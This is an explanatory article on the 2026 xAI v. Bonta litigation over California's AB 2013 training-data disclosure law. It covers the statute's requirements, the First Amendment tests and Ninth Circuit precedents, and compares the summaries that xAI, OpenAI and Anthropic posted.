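# The March 2026 xAI v. Bonta ruling: what lawyers made of it and what it means for AI transparency laws

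## The California law and the constitutional tests it faces

*X.AI LLC v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The plaintiff is xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok models. The press also calls it SpaceXAI since its merger with SpaceX. The defendant is California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and in January asked the court to suspend enforcement during the case, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California denied the request on 4 March 2026. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which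 heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

xAI makes three constitutional claims: that AB 2013 compels speech, that it takes property without payment, and that it is too vague. All of them go back to the wording of a short statute.

### Who has to publish, and when

California Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin proposed AB 2013 in January 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September. Its definitions are in section 3110 of the Civil Code and its duties are in section 3111. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024).

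The duties fall on a "developer", defined as any person, partnership, corporation or state or local agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for use by members of the public. A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. Retraining counts, and so does fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, targeted dataset. In *Scouting the battlefield*, the litigator Haas (2025) pointed out that a firm therefore becomes a developer if it fine-tunes someone else's model and offers it to customers. A firm that uses a model only inside its own finance or personnel office is probably not a developer. Haas gave a harder example, an insurer whose model condenses a long claim file before staff decide the claim, and left it to the courts whether the public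 "uses" such a model. The definition excludes use by the developer's corporate affiliates and by a hospital's medical staff.

Irwin's first drafts covered AI in general, but the enacted law covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. The duty applies to both free and paid systems, according to the official digest in the State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024).

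The law covers systems released on or after 1 January 2022, more than two and a half years before Newsom signed it. That includes every Grok model, since the first came out in November 2023, according to xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Industry groups had wanted existing products exempted. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee saw no clear reason to exempt products that Californians already use, though they conceded in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) that developers might have no record of when they began and stopped using a given dataset. The June 2024 version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), let developers of systems available before 2025 rely on whatever information they could reasonably get, but the enacted text has no such clause.

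Developers had until 1 January 2026 to post documentation for systems already on the market. After that date, they must post it before making a new system, or a substantial modification of an old one, available to Californians. A company that updates its models every few weeks has to decide each time whether the update "materially changes" them. A 2025 technical cleanup of the statutory code, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), kept both requirements.

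### What the summary must cover

The core of the documentation is a "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of the system. It must address twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, in general ranges if the developer likes, with estimates for datasets that keep changing;
4. the types of data points, meaning the labels where a dataset has labels and its general characteristics where it has none;
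5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or lie entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why;
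10. the period of collection, with a notice if collection continues;
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used, or still uses, synthetic data generation, which turns real "seed" data into artificial data with some of the same statistical properties.

The list is a minimum, because the summary must include these topics but is "not limited to" them.

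An amendment added the phrase "high-level summary" to the bill. The earlier draft required a description of each dataset, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that individually harmless details might together let competitors work out exactly what a developer had trained on. It proposed a summary of the datasets as a whole. Later amendments narrowed the topics the summary must cover. In June 2024 the bill still required sample values from the data and a description of any cleaning, but the enacted version requires only the types of data points and a statement of whether the data was cleaned and for what purpose. Legislators never added an exemption for trade secrets, which Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* called unusual, so developers' protection comes from the generality of the summary.

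It is unclear how general the disclosure may be. Six of the twelve topics begin with "whether", which suggests that a one-word answer might be enough. Haas thought a developer might meet the literal requirement on personal information by stating only that the data contain it, without saying what kind or where it came from. But he expected most courts to lean toward fuller disclosure because the legislative record strongly favours transparency. xAI complained in its motion that it could not tell whether the state wanted 100 words or 100 pages.

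The law exempts three kinds of system from the duty. The first is a system whose sole purpose is security and integrity, which covers detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and other illegal acts, and keeping people physically safe. The second is a system whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace. The third is a system that a developer built for national security, military or defence purposes and makes available only to a federal entity. The words "sole" and "only" keep these exemptions narrow, so the law still applies to a general chatbot that the army also uses.

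### Enforcement without a penalty clause

AB 2013 contains no fine and names no enforcer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected enforcement under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute against "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A developer that breaks AB 2013 has arguably committed an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. The California Attorney General's *Civil Fraud* page lists the remedies as an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

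AB 2013 doesn't say what counts as one violation, and the size of the penalty depends heavily on this. Suppose a developer had published nothing about four models. Counting each missing topic for each model would give 48 violations and a maximum penalty of $120,000, a tiny sum for a large AI company. Counting each Californian user would give a far larger sum. For a company mainly worried about secrecy, the injunction is probably the greater threat, because a judge could order the company to publish the details it had withheld.

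The penalty is available only in suits brought in the name of the people (Counsel Stack, *California § 17206*, 2026). Private parties can also sue under the UCL, but only if they have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property (code text on Justia). The California Chamber of Commerce had pressed for a clause ruling out private suits under AB 2013, but legislators did not add one. *Countdown to 2026*, an alert from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, accordingly warned of more private litigation if consumers or businesses can show the necessary harm. Someone who used a free chatbot and never saw a training-data summary would struggle to show a loss of money. Loring's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) describes enforcement as a matter for the Attorney General's discretion, which leaves out private suits that the law allows but few plaintiffs are likely to qualify to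 bring.

### What xAI had to show in March

In January xAI sought a preliminary injunction to stop Bonta from enforcing AB 2013 until the lawsuit ended. xAI said it had to establish four things: that it was substantially likely to succeed on the merits, that it faced a substantial threat of irreparable injury, that this injury outweighed the harm to the state, and that the injunction was in the public interest. It argued that the injury would be irreparable because a trade secret can't be made secret again once it is public.

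Federal courts grant preliminary injunctions sparingly. In *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, a case about two other California statutes, a federal court repeated the Supreme Court's statement that a preliminary injunction is "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right" and requires a "clear showing" by the party seeking it. A party that fails to show it is likely to succeed on the merits loses the motion, however strong its other arguments are.

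xAI failed there. That is a finding about what xAI had proved by March 2026, before either side had gathered evidence through the ordinary course of a lawsuit. It is not a finding that AB 2013 is constitutional. Imagine a judge who privately puts the company's chances at 40 percent. She must deny the injunction, because 40 percent isn't likely, and she may still strike the law down after a trial. Bernal's own words on free speech fit this picture. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but no likelihood of it, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces at length. The title of that post, on a blog written mostly by law professors, goes a step beyond the passage: a failure to prove that a law is probably invalid leaves open whether it is probably valid. Loring put the point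 correctly when he wrote that Bernal had not blessed the law's constitutionality. The practical effect was the same either way, since the law stayed in force.

The burden of proof widens the gap. At a full trial on a free-speech claim, the state has to justify its law, but on this motion xAI had to show that the state would probably fail.

Much also depends on whether a challenge is facial or as-applied. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law's text is unconstitutional no matter whom it applies to. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is unconstitutional in its effect on that plaintiff, and so needs facts about its own situation. xAI brought its speech and property claims as-applied and its vagueness claim both ways, but Bernal treated the whole challenge as as-applied. Bernal therefore declined to answer xAI's question about whether developers must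 document systems they license from others, because xAI had not alleged that it has any such systems.

Two of the three claims allege a taking and vagueness. A taking is a government seizure or destruction of private property, which the Fifth Amendment allows only for public use and with just compensation. The state can take property by appropriating it outright or by regulating it in a way that burdens the owner too heavily. The Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property. A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it requires, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. Judges apply that standard more strictly to laws that affect speech.

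### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak, even about plain facts. A law that makes a company publish something therefore regulates speech. Whether it is constitutional depends on how strictly a judge examines it, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three levels of scrutiny in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

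Courts start with strict scrutiny when a law dictates what a speaker must say. The judge first asks whether the state has a compelling interest, meaning one of the most serious kind, and then whether the law is narrowly tailored to serve it. The state will normally lose at the second step if it could have achieved the same goal with less interference in speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny.

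The state can avoid strict scrutiny by showing that the speech is commercial. Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. How far the category extends beyond that is contested, and the Ninth Circuit has at times included information that helps people decide about a possible purchase.

If the speech is commercial, the Central Hudson test may apply, which takes its name from a 1980 Supreme Court case. Here the judge asks:

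- whether the state's interest is substantial, which is a lower bar than compelling;
- whether the law directly advances that interest;
- whether the law goes further than necessary to do so.

Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny. A law can survive it, but the state has to defend how much speech it compels as well as why.

The Zauderer test, from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer's advertising, is the most lenient, and most disclosure laws reviewed under it survive. It covers only commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Such a disclosure is valid if it is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. "Reasonably related" is much easier to satisfy than "directly advances", and the state does not have to prove that a shorter disclosure would have been inadequate.

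Judges disagree about when to apply Central Hudson and when to apply Zauderer. Some apply Central Hudson to laws that restrict commercial speech and Zauderer to laws that compel it. Others treat Zauderer as an exception and review disclosure requirements that don't qualify for it under Central Hudson. A minority would limit Zauderer to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, which would exclude a law like AB 2013. Bernal leaned toward that limit and applied Central Hudson.

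### Two topics, three tests

Bernal weighed AB 2013 as a whole, but applying the tests to single topics shows how much the choice of test matters. Topic 7 covers whether the datasets include personal information, and topic 2 covers how they further the system's intended purpose. A developer that trained a chatbot on a large scrape of the public web and a licensed collection of medical journals would almost certainly have to answer "yes" on topic 7, since California's definition of personal information covers anything that could reasonably be linked with a particular person or household, even an email address. On topic 2, it might write that the web pages teach the model general language and the journals help it answer health questions.

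The "yes" fits the Zauderer test well. Anyone with access to the data could check it, and it doesn't commit the developer to an opinion on whether training on personal data is right. It is clearly related to helping people who guard their privacy, and giving it takes almost no effort. An honest "no" would take more work because someone would have to search the data. A challenger could reply that privacy in AI training is itself controversial, and some Ninth Circuit panels have found product warnings controversial merely because scientists disagreed about the risk. But the truth of those warnings was in dispute, and nobody disputes that a web scrape contains names.

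The statement about purpose is harder to classify. A developer that says it licensed medical journals to answer health questions is stating a fact about its own plans, but its claim that the journals further that purpose is a judgment and could be wrong. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. They give the source of the data as an example of a safe topic and an assessment of possible bias as a risky one. The purpose topic falls somewhere between the two. In the state's favour, the developer describes its own product in its own words and endorses no official view. A judge could still find that the topic is not purely factual and apply the Central Hudson test to it, while leaving the personal-information topic under the easier test.

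The Central Hudson test depends on the state's purpose. AB 2013 has no purpose clause, so lawyers turn to the legislative record, where Irwin wrote that consumers might use the summaries to judge how far to trust a system, compare it with competitors or work around its weaknesses. Helping buyers choose is plausibly a substantial interest, and protecting privacy plainly is. Disclosing "yes" when asked whether the training data includes personal information advances both interests a little, but nearly every large model would give the same answer, making it useless for comparison. The length of the disclosure isn't a problem for the state, since the answer is a single word.

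The purpose topic makes it hard for the state to satisfy two parts of the same test at once. xAI asked whether it must reveal how it values individual datasets internally or may simply state that the data make its models more effective. A buyer would learn nothing useful from the general statement, so it would barely advance the state's interest. The detailed disclosure might help a buyer, but it would help rival developers more, and a judge could well find that it goes further than necessary. The imaginary developer's line about medical journals may avoid both problems, since a patient would learn something useful from it and a competitor very little. Whether the state could require only that much would depend on evidence about how buyers use such statements, and the court had little of that in March.

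Both topics are vulnerable under strict scrutiny, the purpose topic more so. California's constitution lists privacy among the inalienable rights, so the state could at least argue that its interest in the personal-information topic is compelling. The challenger would answer that the state could inform consumers without compelling developers to address the public. In the same session, legislators were considering AB 3204, a bill to make organisations that train AI on personal information register with the state's privacy agency, which could then publish the list itself. For the purpose topic, the state would need a compelling interest in letting consumers know why a company picked its data, and it is hard to see what that would be. xAI argued that consumers learn more from reports of how a model performs, such as the "model cards" it already publishes with its test results. A judge applying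 Central Hudson would weigh that argument alongside others, but a judge applying strict scrutiny could strike the topic down on that argument alone.

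## Court rulings on forced business disclosures, 2018 to 2025

Until 2018, courts usually applied the lenient Zauderer test to state laws that made businesses publish facts about their products. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace the change to a Supreme Court case about abortion. Most of the rulings that matter to xAI's lawsuit have since come from the Ninth Circuit, whose published opinions bind California's federal trial courts. The two sides disagree most about two of these rulings. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and misinformation. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices.

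### An abortion case unsettles the rules

A 2015 California law required notices from crisis pregnancy centres, which offer pregnancy services and try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state provides free or low-cost care, including abortion, and give them a number to call. Unlicensed centres had to state, on site and in all their advertising, that they had no licence and no licensed medical provider. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court found by five votes to four that both notices probably violated the First Amendment.

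Justice Clarence Thomas refused to apply Zauderer to the licensed clinics' notice because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and those services included abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He added that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform low-income women, but it exempted most of the nearly 1,000 community clinics that serve them, and it could have run an advertising campaign itself.

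The notice required of unlicensed centres failed even assuming that Zauderer applied. California had to prove that the notice was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, but it had no evidence that women mistook these centres for licensed ones. The state also dictated the exact wording, and it required the notice from centres that offered pregnancy tests but not from those that offered over-the-counter contraceptives.

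AB 2013 doesn't dictate the wording of disclosures, and Thomas left some room for laws of that kind. Answering the dissenters, he wrote that the Court did not question "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". But he didn't explain what makes a fact controversial, so the lower courts had to work out whether it was the topic or the statement itself.

### Soft drinks, phones and weedkiller

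The Ninth Circuit gave its first answers in two 2019 cases about city health notices. *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* concerned an ordinance that required a health warning covering a fifth of each advertisement for sugary drinks. An eleven-judge panel, whose rulings bind the court's usual panels of three, held that *Zauderer* governs compelled commercial speech even when the government's aim is public health rather than correcting a misleading advertisement. The panel still blocked the ordinance because San Francisco had not shown that the warning needed to be that large.

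Berkeley won in the Ninth Circuit's *CTIA* (2019). The city required phone shops to tell buyers, on a poster or a handout, that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. CTIA, a wireless trade association, sued. Two of three judges refused to block the notice, finding the text literally true and the burden acceptable. They had reached the same result in 2017, but the Supreme Court had told them to reconsider in light of *NIFLA*. On whether the notice was controversial, Judge William Fletcher wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News, that it does not force shops to "take sides in a heated political controversy". In his view, a factual statement doesn't become controversial merely because someone can tie it to a controversial issue.

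Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought the notice made shops mislead customers about the products they sold. The federal limit is about one-fiftieth of the level at which laboratory animals showed harm, and the agency that sets it has written that exceeding it "does not necessarily imply unsafe operation". A shopper who reads that carrying a phone in a pocket may exceed a safety guideline could easily conclude that the phone is dangerous, even if every line of the notice is accurate. An AI developer could make the same complaint about a disclosure that says only "yes" about personal information.

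The chemical-warning cases support the opposite conclusion. Under Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, businesses must warn people about exposure to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit let stand an order barring new lawsuits over missing warnings for acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) it ruled against the warning for glyphosate, a common weedkiller. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that scientific disagreement about the risks was enough to make these warnings controversial, although neither chemical was the subject of a great political dispute. The glyphosate warning therefore had to pass the Central Hudson test, and it failed. The judges noted that California had a narrower option, which was to post the information on its own website.

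These rulings are hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, because scientists also disagree about phone radiation. The best explanation is probably that Berkeley's notice reported a federal guideline whose existence nobody disputed, while the glyphosate warning conveyed the disputed risk itself. On that reading, California has a strong position on topics such as copyright. Lawyers disagree about whether developers may train on copyrighted books, but a developer can disclose that its data include such books without taking a side.

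### Reports on harmful content

On a single day in July 2024, the same three Ninth Circuit judges heard challenges to two more California laws. Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* came first. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, had challenged a California law on children's privacy. Before launching a service that children were likely to use, a company had to write a report for the state that identified any risk of "material detriment to children" from its handling of data, with a timetable for reducing that risk. The judges rejected California's argument that the First Amendment did not apply because companies sent the reports to the government in confidence. As the Ninth Circuit later recounted in *Stolfi*, they found that the law made companies give subjective opinions on what harms children and turned the companies into "censors for the State".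 They held that these opinions were not commercial speech and that the law failed strict scrutiny.

The plaintiff in *X Corp.* was Elon Musk's social media company, which runs the platform that used to be Twitter. It challenged Assembly Bill 587, a 2022 law that exempts companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, every other platform had to tell the Attorney General whether its terms of service defined six kinds of content:

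- hate speech or racism;
- extremism or radicalisation;
- disinformation or misinformation;
- harassment;
- foreign political interference;
- distribution of controlled substances.

If they did, the company had to supply the definitions. It also had to describe any policies on each category and count the items it had flagged and acted on. The Attorney General would then publish the reports. Leaving out required information could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day.

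The trial judge applied Zauderer and sided with California, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit panel unanimously reversed him. Smith wrote that the reports did not propose a transaction, were not advertisements, and contained nothing that companies had an economic motive to say. The court had sometimes treated product warnings and contract negotiations as commercial speech, but he reasoned that these all told people the terms of an actual or possible deal. AB 587 went further because a report would convey what the company thought of its terms. A platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, he wrote, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind".

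California had defended AB 587 as a transparency measure that helps consumers choose where to get their news. Smith responded with a hypothetical law requiring a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some users would want that information because they might worry about slanted content, but their interest could not make the disclosure commercial speech. This reasoning is a problem for any defence of AB 2013 that rests only on consumers' interest in training data.

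The decision to apply strict scrutiny nearly settled the case, because California did not argue that AB 587 could survive it. Smith suggested that the state could have asked companies whether they moderate certain categories of content, without requiring them to define those categories, or asked for a sample of removed posts. He added that he was not approving either idea.

The ruling has limits that help California now. Smith did not decide whether the state could make platforms report their terms and explain how they enforce them if the law named no particular kinds of content. He distinguished the Texas and Florida disclosure laws because they asked about moderation in general. X Corp. did not appeal over a separate duty to post its terms of service publicly, so that duty stayed in force. The law professor Eric Goldman thought that duty also had serious constitutional defects, and in his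 blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) he advised the Attorney General to be cautious.

Most of AB 2013 looks more like a duty to post terms of service than like the reports Smith blocked. A developer can state how large its datasets are and whether it paid for them without giving an opinion on anything. Two topics come closer to "reasons": how the datasets further the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned or modified them. A developer that removed duplicates can say so harmlessly. One that filtered out text it considered racist might have to reveal a judgment about exactly the kind of content at issue in *X Corp.*

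Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded The Volokh Conspiracy, took part in these disputes. He and a group called Protect the First Foundation filed an amicus brief in *X Corp.*, and he was the lead plaintiff in *Volokh v. James*, a challenge to New York's law on "hateful conduct" on social media. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, issued an opinion in that case in 2025. Volokh's blog coverage of AB 2013 is expert commentary, but he had already litigated against a law of this general type.

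### Oregon's drug-price reports

A 2018 Oregon law applies to drugs that cost $100 or more for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment, and whose price rose at least 10 percent in a year. The manufacturer must report the drug's price history, its generic alternatives, its revenue and profit, the costs of making and marketing it, and the "factors that contributed to the price increase". A state agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, sued. The trial judge struck down the whole reporting requirement, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed him, two to one.

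Judge Lucy Koh treated the reports as commercial speech because they give buyers economic information about specific products on the market, and that information means little apart from a sale. She wrote that hate speech is different because people argue about what it is whether or not they use a social network. PhRMA objected that a company can't explain a price increase without giving an opinion, but Koh replied that it can list the factors it considered as a matter of historical fact. Oregon's lawyer had told the court that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be a satisfactory answer. Koh did not think such an answer was less commercial because it reveals something about internal decisions, though she noted that this might affect whether a disclosure is "purely factual" enough for Zauderer.

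Koh never decided whether Zauderer applied, because she found that the law passed the harder Central Hudson test, which she applied generously. She accepted that consumer curiosity is generally not a substantial interest, but Oregon wanted buyers to negotiate on more equal terms, and the state is a big buyer itself. In 2022 it spent more than $1.3 billion on prescription drugs for people in its public health programmes. The trial judge had wanted evidence that the reports would lower prices. Koh answered that the law aimed to inform buyers, and that common sense was enough to show that publishing information would inform them. On whether Oregon demanded too much, she noted that PhRMA had not proposed a narrower disclosure.

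California can use much of this reasoning to defend AB 2013, which also concerns specific products on the market. But Oregon's manufacturers report to an agency, which publishes the information, while AB 2013 makes developers publish the summaries on their own websites. Koh counted the agency's role in the Oregon law's favour, since courts have repeatedly called publication by the state the narrower method. She suggested, without deciding, that judges should not presume strict scrutiny for reports to the government unless the law demands political or ideological statements. For laws that make companies publish information themselves, she accepted that strict scrutiny is the usual starting point unless the speech is commercial.

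PhRMA also argued that Oregon would take its members' property every time the agency published a trade secret in the public interest. All three judges rejected the claim. Because PhRMA had brought a facial challenge, it needed to show that every such publication would be a taking. By PhRMA's own account, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the agency had not published one. The majority applied the Penn Central test for regulatory takings, which weighs the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action, and found that none of these factors supported PhRMA. The ruling doesn't settle xAI's as-applied claim, which concerns a law with no trade-secret exemption.

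Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the free speech question. He had little objection to making companies disclose prices and revenue, but he objected to making them disclose the reasons behind a price. Someone buying a Ford pickup, he wrote, doesn't expect the dealer to reveal management's estimates of how competitors will price theirs. He also did not accept that drug prices are less political than hate speech, and cited a 2024 Gallup survey in which 47 percent of respondents ranked cutting drug costs among the most important issues for their vote.

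Bea's strongest point was about consistency with *X Corp.* California's AB 587 also required companies to disclose historical facts, namely what their policies were, and a company without a policy could answer "not applicable". If that kind of reasoning is enough to uphold Oregon's law, it is hard to see why it was not enough to uphold California's. The majority's best answer is that California had picked the categories and that they were politically loaded. A three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier one, so both decisions stand and later judges have to reconcile them.

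### How far commercial speech extends

*Stolfi* treats economic facts about a product as commercial speech, while *X Corp.* excludes a company's views on a contested public issue. Training data doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is neither a term of sale, like a price, nor an opinion, and neither ruling decides how to treat it. California can compare it to the ingredients on a food packet, which tell a shopper what went into the product. A challenger can use Smith's hypothetical about managers to argue that many facts interest customers without being part of any deal. The comparison with ingredients seems stronger, because training data shapes what the product does and a manager's party membership may not.

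Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges, without saying so, are warier of disclosures that imply a product is harmful, or that undercut the company's own message, than of disclosures that tell users how a product works. They concede that this is not a formal rule. It fits the glyphosate ruling well but the Berkeley ruling badly, since a notice about radiation is unlikely to help sell phones. Most of AB 2013's topics would belong to the safer second group, with copyright and personal information the most likely exceptions. In 2026, PhRMA made the scope of *Stolfi* the first question in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court.

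### Whether Zauderer reaches beyond deception

The lawyer in Zauderer advertised that he would charge a fee only if his clients won, and Ohio required such lawyers to disclose that clients might still owe some costs. Because the Supreme Court has applied the Zauderer test only to disclosures that prevent deception, a minority of judges would limit the test to those disclosures. Under that view, California would lose its easiest way to win the xAI case.

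In *American Beverage* and *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit declined to limit Zauderer to disclosures that prevent deception. Courts have also applied Zauderer to cigarette warnings, country-of-origin labels on meat and companies' explanations for buying back their own shares. In 2019, CTIA asked the Supreme Court whether the test applies beyond preventing deception. The justices declined the case that December, according to SCOTUSblog's *CTIA*, but such a refusal sets no precedent.

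Both sides can cite Thomas's opinion in *NIFLA*. He described *Zauderer* as a ruling about commercial advertising and the terms on which services are available, which sounds narrow. But he did not mention deception in his assurance about factual disclosures for commercial products. Under Koh's method in *Stolfi*, a judge can apply *Central Hudson* first and has to decide whether *Zauderer* applies only if the law might fail that test.

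## The lawsuit and the summaries developers posted, December 2025 to February 2026

Four months after the Ninth Circuit decided *Stolfi*, xAI filed a complaint against Bonta that PPC Land counted at 55 pages. It asked the court to declare AB 2013 unconstitutional and issue a permanent injunction, according to a client alert from the law firm Goodwin (2026). Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted the complaint's basic premise, that details about training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI moved for a preliminary injunction on 16 January 2026. Its legal team included five lawyers from Clement & Murphy, a firm best known for its Supreme Court work.

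In the motion, xAI gave about eight pages to property, four to speech and two to vagueness. It argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets, and that making it publish them without compensation is a taking. On speech, it argued that AB 2013 discriminates by content and viewpoint and so must pass strict scrutiny. It added that the law would fail any test because it does so little for consumers. On vagueness, it objected that the statute does not define "dataset" or specify how "high-level" a summary should be.

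xAI's notice set the hearing for 23 February in Riverside. The two sides also fought over whether California planned to enforce the law at all. The state had responded to a court order on the subject, and on 3 March xAI complained to Bernal that the response did not properly tell the court and the company about any planned enforcement, as Weld (2026), in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Bernal ruled the next day.

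Enforcement plans matter in a case like this because a federal court will usually hear a challenge to a law that nobody has yet enforced only if the plaintiff faces a credible threat. A promise from Bonta to leave xAI alone would have removed most of that threat. xAI had some reason to expect the opposite: California's Justice Department had requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

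### What xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic posted

xAI had posted a training-data summary before it asked for the injunction. The summary is easy to overlook on the last pages of the company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025), a safety policy written for a different California law and last updated on 30 December, the day after the complaint. In a footnote to the motion, xAI described the summary as a precaution that reveals no trade secrets and said California might well find it insufficient. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), published on the day of the motion, compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries and remarked on the lack of any from other developers.

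OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in only about 260 words, so it doesn't distinguish chatbots from image generators. xAI's summary is somewhat longer, though it repeats a sentence about data sources. Anthropic's is the longest of the three and addresses the statutory topics one at a time.

On the first topic, the sources or owners of the datasets, all three companies list nearly the same broad groups: public internet material, data from other companies, data from users and paid workers, and synthetic data. None of them names a dataset, a website or a publisher. Goodwin noted that Anthropic says it gathers web pages with its own general-purpose crawler, while OpenAI doesn't explain how it collects public data. xAI discloses that it used user data in every Grok model except the first.

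The summaries differ more on other topics. Anthropic's answers here are as Goodwin and the writer Tyler Johnston reported them; Johnston's article is Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

| Topic | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
| Types of data | Not stated | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
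| Copyright | Public-domain data and data xAI has "the necessary rights" to use | Some "may be protected by copyright" | May include material under others' rights |
| Bought or licensed | Some datasets | Data from partners | Data from commercial arrangements |
| Personal information | May "incidentally" include it | May include it | "Incidentally" present in internet data |
| Aggregate consumer information | May "incidentally" include it | May include it | May include it |
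| Collection period | Since March 2023, ongoing | Since about 2018, ongoing | Varies by model, partly ongoing |
| First use | Month when training began, for eight models | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used | Used |

Tokens are the small chunks of text or other data that a model processes. Anthropic's "billions" is hard to take at face value. Johnston estimated that it is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, noting that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Four orders is plausible if "billions" means a few billion. Six would imply more than a quadrillion tokens, over twenty times the 45 trillion that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported in July for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling model. Few readers would take "billions" to include trillions, though Anthropic could reply that a trillion is a thousand billion.

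The summaries also differ in the dates they give. xAI lists the month it began training each model, which is more than either rival offers, although the statute asks when the developer first used the datasets. Four of the models, from Grok 3 to Grok 4 Fast, are all listed as starting in September 2024, which suggests that they share an early stage of training. OpenAI gives 2021, which is odd because it released GPT-3 in 2020, unless the date covers only the systems subject to AB 2013. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, for the period in which it collected public data. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and found no such period.

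xAI says its datasets further its aim of building AI that is "maximally truth-seeking" and speeds up scientific discovery. OpenAI says data help its systems understand language and the world. Both descriptions of purpose would fit almost any dataset. The summaries also cover data cleaning. OpenAI says it processes data to make its models perform better and more accurately, and xAI says it does so to make training easier. OpenAI also says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its data, while xAI names nothing that it removes. Anthropic goes further and describes tools that obscure sensitive data.

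AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information, and all three companies avoid a plain yes. Anthropic says its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in the material collected. Johnston objected that anyone could have written this without looking at the data, and that the law is meant to make developers look before they answer. He's right about the purpose of the question. Checking trillions of tokens for every kind of consumer statistic would be a large job, but no company needs to do that to answer "yes" about personal information in a scrape of the web.

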